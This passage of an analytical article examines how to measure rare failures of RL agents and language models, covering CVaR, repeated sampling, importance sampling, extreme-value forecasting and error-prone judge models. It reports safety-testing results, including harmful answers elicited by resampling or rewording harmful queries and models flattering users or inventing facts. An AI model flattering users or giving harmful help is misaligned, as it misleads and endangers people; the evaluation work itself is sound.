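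Chan and colleagues recommend dividing each measure taken after training by the algorithm's median performance, so the result for SAC and TD3 means that they lost a larger share of their usual performance in bad rollouts than other algorithms did. Their bad rollouts may still have had the highest scores. For example, suppose one algorithm has a median of 1,000 and a CVaR of 600, and another has a median of 200 and a CVaR of 180. The first ranks lower, at 0.6 against 0.9, although its bad rollouts score three times as high as the other's typical ones.

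In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) applied CVaR across rollouts to agents that defend simulated computer networks. They compared reward functions, with 25 training runs for each, and tested the final policies for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The score was the number of machines the attacker controlled, including machines that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which the simulators' own rewards miss. They calculated CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes.

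Many simulators use dense rewards, which penalise an agent for every compromised machine and every costly action. Bates and colleagues found that sparse rewards, which respond only to a few important outcomes, generally produced agents with better average results and lower tail risk. The exception was a penalty that applied only when the attacker held the whole network, which gave the worst average results of any reward function in one of the two simulators.

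### Stochastic dominance over prompts

*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues at IBM, 2024) ranks language models by second-order stochastic dominance, which compares their CVaRs at every tail level. The tail here is the set of prompts on which a model's answers score worst. The paper uses an existing dataset of 12 models' answers to about 5,000 instructions and scores each answer with eight automatic metrics.

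To merge the metrics into one score, they first replaced each metric's value with its percentile among all the answers from all the models. They then took a weighted geometric mean:

R = F₁^λ₁ × F₂^λ₂ × … × F₈^λ₈

Here Fᵢ is the answer's percentile on metric i, as a number from 0 to 1, and the weights λᵢ add to 1. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 50th percentile on both scores 0.5. An answer at the 90th percentile on one and the 10th on the other scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so a very good result on one metric doesn't make up for a very bad result on the other.

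Converting scores to percentiles keeps the order of the answers but not the distances between them. The worst answer in the dataset gets almost the same percentile whether it is slightly or vastly worse than the second worst, so the conversion discards some of the information about severity that makes CVaR more useful than a percentile as a measure of tail risk.

Often neither of two models dominates the other, as with agents B and F, so Nitsure and colleagues measure how far each model is from dominating. They multiply CVaR by the tail level, plot the result for both models at every level from 0 to 100%, and square the gaps between the two curves. A model's violation ratio is the share of the total squared gap that comes from levels where the other model is ahead. The model with the lowest average ratio against the other models ranks first.

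This method gives the extreme tail little weight. Agent B scores 0 in 4% of its runs and 75 in the rest, while agent F always scores 60. At the 4% level, F's CVaR is 60 points higher, but the method multiplies this gap by 0.04, which reduces it to 2.4. At the 100% level, B's mean is 12 points higher, and the multiplier of 1 leaves that gap unchanged. B's violation ratio is only 0.01, so the method strongly favors B, although a user who can't tolerate a score of 0 would choose F.

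Nitsure and colleagues compared their ranking with one by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts a model's wins over other models and ignores the margins. They also had ChatGPT compare the answers in pairs, and ranked the models by second-order dominance on its verdicts. These are the positions of six of the 12 models:

| Model | Mean win rate | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance | Second-order, ChatGPT's verdicts |
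|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGLM | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Flan-T5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Llama 7B | 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| StableLM | 8 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| MPT-7B | 12 | 12 | 10 | 10 |

Mean win rate and second-order dominance order 13 of the 66 model pairs differently, and ten of those pairs include Flan-T5 or StableLM. Nitsure and colleagues cite Flan-T5 as an example of how win rates can hide a model's risk. ChatGPT's judgments support Flan-T5's low ranking.

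But most of Flan-T5's fall comes from comparing whole distributions instead of counting wins, and little comes from emphasis on the tail. First-order dominance, which compares the models' percentiles and weights them all equally, already puts Flan-T5 in 11th place. A win rate also isn't a mean, so this disagreement isn't evidence that ranking by the tail would differ from ranking by the average score.

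### The worst 5% of 901 prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models by CVaR. Each model gave one response to each of 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects such as race, gender and disability. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every response without being told which model wrote it. The researchers turned the judgments into four harm scores from 0 to 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

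If the four scores for a response are h₁ to h₄, its total risk is

L = −log(1 − h₁) − log(1 − h₂) − log(1 − h₃) − log(1 − h₄)

A harmless response has an L of 0, and higher is worse. The logarithm makes L rise steeply as the score for any single kind of harm approaches 1. A score of 0.9 on one kind of harm adds 2.3 to L, and 0.99 adds 4.6. CVaR is the average of L over a model's worst 46 prompts.

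| Model | Mean risk | CVaR | Rank by mean | Rank by CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 | 6 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 | 11 | 11 |

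The two rankings of all 11 models differ only in the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which swap second and third place. The two models' confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap may be due to chance.

The results in the table don't support Abhishek and colleagues' conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. As an example, they contrast Claude Sonnet 4.5 with DeepSeek-Chat, whose CVaR is more than three times as high. But DeepSeek-Chat's mean is eight times as high, so the mean separates the two models more clearly. Across all 11 models, the highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is five times the lowest. They also say that gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat switch order under CVaR, but these models rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

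The ranking is more sensitive to the choice of judges than to the choice between mean and CVaR. The rank correlations that Abhishek and colleagues report imply that leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reverses three of the 55 pairs of models, and that changing the tail level to 10% or 2.5% reverses one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both a judge and the best-rated model, although leaving out a judge never changed the ranking much. The researchers acknowledge that a model can also get a low risk score by refusing to answer.

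They suggest using CVaR to exclude models whose tail risk exceeds a chosen limit, which can be done even if the two rankings are the same. The limit is hard to choose because a risk of 3.5 doesn't translate directly into harm to people.

### CVaR as a target when a language model writes programs

The clearest disagreement between the mean and CVaR comes from a study that used them as targets for a search. In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) built TAILOR, a system in which a language model writes heuristics, which are quick rules for problems too hard to solve exactly, such as how to pack jobs onto servers. The model proposes a program, the system tests it on many workloads, and the model uses the score to write a better one.

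TAILOR measures the tail over workloads. For each workload, it subtracts the existing heuristic's cost from the new heuristic's cost, so a workload with a high cost under every heuristic doesn't count against the new one.

In one experiment, requests for computing time arrive one by one, and a heuristic must accept or reject each without knowing how many more will come. The existing rule accepts requests in order of arrival until the server is full. Claude Opus 5 wrote new heuristics for several targets, with five independent searches per target. The table gives average results on real request streams from later days than those used in the searches. Gains are relative to the existing rule, so higher is better.

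| Target of the search | Average gain | Streams with a loss | Average gain on the worst 5% of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean gain, with difficult streams added | 39.0% | 10.4% | −12.2% |
| 5th percentile of the value of accepted requests | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 5th percentile of the gain | 12.3% | 0.2% | 4.1% |
| 1st percentile of the gain | 8.7% | under 0.01% | 4.6% |
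| CVaR of the gain | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% |

The two targets with the highest average gains have the worst tails. Heuristics tuned for the mean turned away low-value requests to leave room for better ones that might come later. This worked well on long streams, but short ones often ended with the server partly empty. Adding difficult streams to the search didn't help, because a heuristic can still have the highest mean if larger gains elsewhere outweigh those losses. Heuristics tuned for CVaR limited how many requests they turned away early on.

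Targeting the 5th percentile of the gain produced the same average gain as targeting CVaR, but targeting CVaR did better on the worst 5% of streams. The percentile doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond the cutoff, so a search that targets it isn't rewarded for making them smaller. Targeting the 5th percentile of the value accepted, without subtracting the existing rule's result, did much worse in the tail. Some streams contain few valuable requests, so a low value on them doesn't indicate a bad heuristic.

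CVaR leads in the last column partly because the search was designed to raise that column. More surprisingly, targeting CVaR also gave better averages than targeting the mean in two other experiments. The average gain was 14% larger on a task that packs virtual machines onto servers, and 66% larger (7.84% against 4.71%) on a task that chooses locations for servers. A perfect search for the highest mean would do at least as well on the mean as any other search, at least on the workloads used in the search, so CVaR seems to have guided an imperfect search better in these two experiments.

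The five searches for each target also show how much the language model itself varies between runs. The standard deviation of the average gain across the five searches was 17.3 points when the target was the mean and 0.8 points when it was CVaR. This variation matters to a company that runs the search only once, but the tail in Karimi and colleagues' CVaR doesn't include it.

#### The worst case as a target

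Karimi and colleagues also tried to reduce the single worst result. A separate program looked for small problems on which a heuristic fell furthest short of the best possible solution, and the language model tried to shrink that shortfall. They then tested the heuristics on larger workloads:

- On a matching task, where a heuristic accepts or rejects possible pairings as they arrive, the worst-case target led to large losses in the tail, while the CVaR target led to gains.
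- On a network traffic task, the two targets did about equally well.
- On a task that packs items as they arrive, neither target produced an average gain in the tail. Heuristics from the worst-case target lost to the existing rule on 11% of workloads, compared with 0.08% for CVaR.

The worst-case search used small problems and the CVaR search used full-sized ones, so the comparison changes both the objective and the problem size. It is good evidence that failures on small problems are a poor guide to large ones, but weaker evidence against targeting the worst result on full-sized workloads.

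#### Certifying the result

Karimi and colleagues found a way to use subadditivity to compare two heuristics. The amount by which the new heuristic falls short of the best possible solution equals the old heuristic's shortfall plus the difference in cost between the two. With CVaR measured as a loss, subadditivity gives

CVaR(new shortfall) ≤ CVaR(old shortfall) + CVaR(new cost − old cost)

If the last term is negative, the new heuristic has a smaller tail shortfall than the old one, and checking this doesn't require computing the best possible solution. The average cost must also be lower, because the mean of the differences can't exceed the mean of the worst 5% of them. Percentiles don't provide such a guarantee.

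The actual improvement can be much larger than the guaranteed one. The researchers checked the guarantee by solving 28,000 small server-location problems exactly. The old heuristic's tail shortfall was 2,173. The guaranteed reduction was between 6 and 28, depending on the search, and the actual reductions were between 1,685 and 2,157.

A negative CVaR in a sample could be luck, so Karimi and colleagues usually tested each finished heuristic on about 28,000 new workloads and calculated an upper bound on its CVaR with 99% confidence. They used the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, as Thomas and Learned-Miller did. This meant counting 0.9% of workloads as if they had the worst loss the heuristic could produce.

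The researchers ran five searches on each of seven tasks and certified 24 of the 35. They certified all five for accepting requests, packing virtual machines, and packing items known in advance. They certified four for network traffic, three for server locations, two for matching, and none for packing items as they arrive. For the virtual machines, they could test every workload in the population, so they needed no confidence bound.

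A heuristic can fail certification without being bad. All five server-location heuristics had a negative CVaR in the sample. Three of them compare their answer with the old heuristic's and keep the better one, so they can never do worse than the old heuristic. The other two lack this check, so the bound had to allow for an enormous loss on untested workloads.

Some tasks can't be certified, such as an eighth task that assigns jobs to machines. The old heuristic was already provably optimal on about 35% of workloads, so no replacement could beat it there, and the average of the worst 5% of differences could never be negative. Karimi and colleagues therefore didn't run the search.

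### Hard prompts and unlucky runs

A finished TAILOR heuristic is an ordinary program. The ones that accept or reject requests give the same result every time on the same stream, because they base each decision only on the request, the space left and the rejections so far. A language model's responses to the same prompt can vary between runs, so a bad score may mean that the prompt is hard for the model or that the model was unlucky on that run. A tail over prompts with one response each, as in *SHARP*, can't distinguish these explanations, and neither can *Prompt Risk Control*, which also takes its tail over queries.

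Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts. The consistent model always scores 20 on 100 of the prompts and 80 on the other 900. The erratic model has a 10% chance of scoring 20 on each prompt and otherwise scores 80. Both have a mean of 74, and with one response per prompt, both have a CVaR of 20.

Repeated runs separate the two models, provided the tester doesn't choose the worst prompts and score them with the same runs:

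| Measure | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR with one response per prompt | 20 | 20 |
| CVaR over each prompt's average of five runs | 20 | 54 |
| Average of fresh runs on the worst 50 prompts | 20 | 74 |

The erratic model has the same expected score on every prompt, so its true CVaR over prompt averages is 74. The estimate from five runs per prompt is 54, because the 50 prompts with the lowest averages are those that had two or more bad runs by chance. Fresh runs on those prompts remove the bias, since their scores don't depend on the earlier ones.

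The same idea gives a simple estimate of how much of a tail is luck:

share due to luck = (average of fresh runs on the tail prompts − CVaR) / (mean − CVaR)

This is (74 − 20) / (74 − 20) = 1 for the erratic model and 0 for the consistent model. Most real models would fall between 0 and 1.

With several runs of every prompt, a tester can also split the variance into difficulty and luck, as Wang did for benchmark scores. The prompt averages still contain some luck, so with k runs per prompt

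variance due to difficulty = variance of the prompt averages − (average variance within a prompt) / k

Both models have a total variance of 324. With five runs per prompt, the erratic model's variance within a prompt is 324 and the variance of its prompt averages is about 65. Subtracting 324/5 from that leaves about 0 for differences in prompt difficulty. The consistent model's variance within a prompt is 0 and the variance of its prompt averages is 324, so differences in difficulty account for all of its variance.

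Abhishek and colleagues attribute 13.9% of the variance in their risk scores to the model and 25.8% to the prompt. The remaining 60.3% combines prompts that are hard for one model but not for others, luck in the model's response, and luck in the judging. How hard the prompts are for a given model would explain only about 30% of the variance in that model's scores if this remainder were all luck, and nearly all of the variance if it came entirely from prompts that are hard for particular models. The researchers say their study doesn't address the randomness of responses.

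In a second experiment, on toxic language, Nitsure and colleagues had five models each complete about 20,000 prompts ten times at temperature 1. About half the prompts were already toxic. They could have used the repeated completions to separate chance from prompt difficulty, but they pooled all of the roughly 200,000 completions per model, so a prompt that led to toxic text all ten times counted the same as ten prompts that each did so once.

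The paper's toxicity results also show how much a ranking can depend on what the grader reads. Llama 2 70B ranked fourth of the five models by second-order dominance when the grader read only the completions of toxic prompts, but first when the grader read each prompt together with its completion.

Subtracting a baseline's score on each prompt, as TAILOR does on each workload, removes the effect of difficulty that both systems share. For language models, however, the difference also includes random variation from both the baseline and the new model. Suppose a tester compares the erratic model with an exact copy of itself, using one response from each per prompt. On 9% of prompts, the copy scores 20 and the original scores 80, so the worst 5% of differences are all −60 and the copy looks far worse than the original. Averaging several runs of each model before subtracting would reduce this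 error.

Estimating how much of a tail is due to luck can require few extra responses. Abhishek and colleagues collected 9,911 responses from 11 models. Running each model once more on each of its 46 worst prompts would have added 506 responses, enough to estimate the share due to luck. Identifying which of those prompts are reliably hard would take several more runs of each.

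## Sampling for failures much rarer than one run in twenty

A few extra runs can show how much of a 5% tail is luck, but they will almost never include a failure that happens once in thousands of runs. Such failures also barely change tail measures at the 5% level. Suppose an agent fails one run in 10,000. Its 5th percentile is a perfect 1, and the pass/fail formula gives a CVaR of 1 − 0.0001/0.05 = 0.998. But if customers start a million runs a day, the agent fails about 100 times a day. The effect on CVaR is just as small with graded scores. An agent that scores 0 in one run out of 10,000 and 75 in all the others has a CVaR of 74.85.

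At a tail level of 0.01%, the pass/fail agent's CVaR would be 0, but a tester can't estimate it without finding some failures. Researchers who study rare failures mostly estimate the failure rate directly.

### The rule of three

The reasoning that gave 59 clean runs for a limit of 5% works for any limit. After n independent clean runs, the highest failure rate f that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

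(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.00. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n, a result called the rule of three. To show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

A good agent can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 clean runs. At one in 100,000, it has a 74% chance. A tester who wants to allow for one failure has to plan about 47,400 runs from the start. Measuring a failure rate takes far more runs than putting a limit on it:

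| Failure rate | Clean runs to show that the rate is lower | Runs if one may fail | Runs to estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 10 million |

The last row corresponds to 99.999% reliability, which engineers call "five nines". Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, give the same figure of 10 million samples and conclude that plain sampling is impractical at this level. A system with five nines fails 10 times in a million queries, compared with 1,000 times for a system with three nines.

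### Asking the same question again

Many safety benchmarks ask each question only once or a few times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) tested four models on 90 prompts, repeating identical prompts up to 100 times. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark whose risk categories are based on regulations and policies. The method takes its name from electronics, where engineers use heat or high voltage to make weak parts fail sooner.

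With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, where 1 is the safest possible score. With 100 runs per prompt at the same temperature, GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of runs and Gemma failed 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few runs per prompt can miss large differences in risk.

The number of runs alone can't explain this, because an average over three runs is noisier than one over 100 but has the same expected value. Under Broadwater's scoring, which gives half a point for a response that neither refuses nor provides harmful content, the 100-run results correspond to scores of 0.924 for GPT-OSS and 0.876 for Gemma. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps that large over 270 runs per model. Something else, perhaps the grading, probably differed between the two tests.

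The comparison also depends heavily on what counts as a failure:

| Definition of failure | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Either of those, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were responses without an explicit refusal. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, had instructions to fail such responses to harmful requests even if their content was safe. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, which is rarely dangerous.

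In the four-model comparison, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 barely changed the failure rates of three models and lowered GPT-OSS's from about 8% to 3%, so temperature did not work as the intended stress for bringing failures out sooner. These failures are also common enough for an ordinary test to find. By the rule of three, 100 runs of a prompt without a failure only show that its failure rate is below 3%.

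In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful queries. The queries came from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests such as how to write a scam email, and contained none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

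| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one greedy answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is the harmful counterpart of pass@k. A query with a one in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 10,000 attempts, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B is compatible with a model that nearly always refuses. That rate is still worrying if a malicious user can ask without limit and needs only one harmful answer. Some of the increase may also come from sampling the repeated answers at temperature 1.

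Which model ranks as safer depends on the number of samples per query. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B when there were few samples, but to more queries after about 1,000 samples per query. This can happen when one model has a substantial chance of harm on a few queries and the other has a tiny chance on many. A company whose users rarely repeat a request could reasonably prefer a different model from a company that expects persistent attackers.

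### Importance sampling

Collecting 10,000 answers per query is too expensive for routine testing. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a different model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the shifted model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k answers x₁ to xₖ from the shifted model, the estimated failure rate of the tested model is

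(1/k) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the tested model divided by its probability under the shifted model. Suppose a query has only one possible harmful answer, which the tested model gives once in 10,000 runs and the shifted model gives half the time. The answer's weight is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs of the shifted model, about 250 answers are harmful, so the estimate is about 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which matches the tested model's true rate. In 500 runs of the tested model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

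In this example, plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to be equally precise. In practice, the reduction in runs is much smaller because a harmful answer can take countless forms, each with its own weight. Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each model to make harmful answers more likely, while keeping it close enough to the original that the weights didn't vary too much. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

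The shifted model has to be able to give every harmful answer that the tested model might give, and it shouldn't give any of them too rarely. Suppose the tested model has two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The shifted model gives the first kind half the time but the second only once in 10,000 runs. A sample of 500 will miss the second kind 95% of the time, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 5% of samples, the estimate will be at least ten times too high. The estimate is right on average, but a tester with only one sample has no warning that the estimate is wrong.

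Angell and colleagues could check their method only on queries where plain sampling had produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, and they left out the rest. A single harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with true rates from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, so even the reference figures are imprecise at that level. For one query, the method estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at five in a trillion, which no feasible experiment could confirm.

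The researchers also estimated how often two models flatter users or invent facts in response to harmless but leading questions, such as one about the mating habits of the "Pacific Tree Octopus". Importance sampling helped most with flattery, the rarer behavior.

An accurate estimate for one wording of a query may be a poor guide to another. The researchers had Grok-3 reword 309 of the queries in 25 ordinary ways each. For a query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical change, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

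### Finding the inputs that fail

Importance sampling can also shift the questions instead of the model. Kim and colleagues used nine templates from GSM8K, a set of elementary maths problems, and varied the names and numbers in each to make about 100,000 versions. Failures clustered on particular values. In a juggling problem, for example, 82% of GPT-OSS-20B's failures at low reasoning effort occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In one case it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

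Their method, the cross-entropy method, first draws every value with equal probability. It records which versions the model gets wrong, makes the values in those versions more likely, and repeats this for ten rounds. The final estimate weights each failure by its original probability divided by its new one, as in the formula above. A share of the draws always comes from the original distribution, which stops any weight from becoming very large.

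The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. With the same setting of the method, however, the median saving across all combinations of model, template and voting was a little under threefold, and a few combinations saved nothing.

The savings also depend on majority voting. The researchers generated several answers to each problem and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong. On the template with the 156-fold saving, voting over four answers instead of 16 almost eliminated the saving. Voting filters out occasional slips and leaves the problems that a model consistently gets wrong, which are easier to find. But a user who asks once is exposed to the slips too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on single answers, so it measures failures caused by hard inputs better than failures caused by chance in a single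 run.

With 16 votes, the failure rates on one template were 0.025% for GPT-OSS, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An ordinary benchmark would score all three at nearly 100%, but these rates are 25 to 61 times the five-nines limit. Some other combinations had no failures in a million samples, which puts their rates below about five in a million at the researchers' stricter confidence level of 99%. Those samples reused stored answers, so they are weaker evidence than a million fresh ones.

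### Forecasting from the worst queries

A company may want to know about failures that its tests haven't produced at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory to predict them. Each query has some probability of eliciting a harmful answer. The more queries people send, the higher the largest of these probabilities is likely to be. If Q(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, the method assumes that for large n

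−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−b)

and fits the constants b and c to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Under this formula, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in n. Suppose Q is 0.1% for one query in 100 and 1% for one in 1,000. Then −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Another fall of a third takes it to 3.1, so the forecast for one query in 10,000 is 4.6%, and for one in 100,000 it is 13%.

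Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. Since the forecasts in that 72% were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

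To avoid sampling thousands of answers per query, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This understates the chance of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. The researchers suggested importance sampling as a remedy. Angell and colleagues later used it to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They then used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst probabilities among the rest, with good accuracy. This test was easier than a hundredfold extrapolation, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and a random split can put rewordings of the same query in both.

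Angell and colleagues' method requires a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release for their leading models. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needed only to send prompts and read the responses. They generated random prompts and looked for extremely long or repetitive responses, which waste computing power. Their method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses, varies them to get new prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps a tenth of the prompts in each of two rounds, and 20% of the final set produce responses beyond the chosen threshold, the estimated probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002.

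This worked on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. It relies on a score that shows which prompts are closer to the threshold. Length is such a score, but a pass/fail judgement of harm wouldn't work because it doesn't show how close a passing prompt is to failing. Eshra and colleagues also used greedy decoding, so their tail reflects only variation across prompts, whereas Angell and colleagues' estimates for a single query reflect only variation across repeated runs.

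### Judges that err more often than models fail

All of these methods count failures, and a judge that wrongly reports failures can easily produce more of them than the model does. If a judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share e of good runs, the failure rate it reports is on average

s × f + e × (1 − f)

Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs. In a million runs, it flags 90 real failures and about 10,000 good runs. The reported failure rate is 1.009%, about 100 times the true rate, and a model that never failed would have a reported rate of 1.000%.

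*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the judges that monitor the AI products that the company MagicSchool makes for schools. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags checked were real failures. A second judge model disagreed with 94% of the 140,000 failures that the first had reported over six months. One upgrade to a judge model cut the measured pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, though the products hadn't changed.

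The team rewrote the grading instructions to fail only clear violations, chose a judge model for each type of failure, and often required several runs of the judge to agree. After these changes, 43 of 88 flags were real failures. The new judges also caught all 570 deliberately obvious failures in a test set, though this doesn't show that they would catch subtle ones.

Running a judge repeatedly removes only its random errors. One of MagicSchool's judges checked for incomplete answers and flagged a test case only if all five of its verdicts were failures. It flagged 20 of 2,482 cases, all wrongly. If its errors were independent, each verdict would need a 38% false-alarm rate to produce that many flags. The judge was probably making the same mistake on the same cases every time.

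A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978 that amounts to

f = (reported rate − e) / (s − e)

and estimate the two error rates from a set of answers that people have also graded. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in those estimates. This works well for a failure rate of 20%. For one in 10,000, it would require an extraordinarily precise value of e. If e is about 1%, people would have to grade nearly a million good answers just to bring its standard error down to one in 10,000, which is as large as the failure rate itself.

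*Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the pass mark instead of the estimate. If a company wants a failure rate below one in 10,000, the judge in the example would have to flag less than 1.0089% of runs, and the test would have to distinguish that from the 1.0000% it would flag if there were no failures. It is more practical for people to read the flagged runs, as MagicSchool's staff did, and to check a sample of the others for missed failures.

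Importance sampling doesn't reduce judge error, and a single mistake can badly distort its estimate. In the earlier example with one harmful answer, the tested model almost always refuses and the shifted model refuses half the time, so a refusal has a weight of 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 runs, the estimate rises by 2/500, or 0.4 percentage points, which is 40 times the true failure rate.

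False alarms could also inflate the share of queries with at least one harmful answer among 10,000. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer on 63% of queries even if the model never gave a harmful one. But Olmo-3-7B had at least one flagged answer on only 17.9% of queries, so if the judge's errors were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about two of Olmo's answers in 100,000. The judge may make more mistakes on other models' answers, but it would have to make far more than on Olmo's to account for the 74% on Llama-3.1-8B.

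### Independent runs and realistic prompts

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent. Broadwater makes the same assumption and warns that shared servers and other common causes may make the resulting uncertainty estimates too optimistic. Dependence between runs doesn't change the expected number of failures, but it can cluster them. An agent that fails one run in 10,000 will average 100 failures per million runs, but they might all come in one bad hour after weeks without any. A test that misses that hour will record no failures, however many runs it includes.

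Runs of the same prompt are a common source of dependence. Suppose a tester runs each of 300 prompts 100 times and all 30,000 runs pass. This is good evidence about those prompts. But if one prompt in 1,000 always makes the agent fail, there is a 74% chance that the 300 include no such prompt. The failure rate in use could then be one in 1,000, ten times the limit given by the rule of three. The clusters that Kim and colleagues found in maths problems suggest that this danger is realistic. For a limit that applies to new prompts, it is safest to use each prompt once.

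The prompts also have to resemble those in actual use. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. The failure rate on harmful queries is very different from the rate on all queries. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a model helps with one in 1,000 of those, it fails once per million requests overall, but 1,000 times per million in a test made up only of harmful queries.

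Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. OpenAI has a method that aims to estimate this by testing models on conversations like those in real use. As Eshra and colleagues note, it loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough, because it counts failures directly and so needs as many runs as any other plain sampling method.
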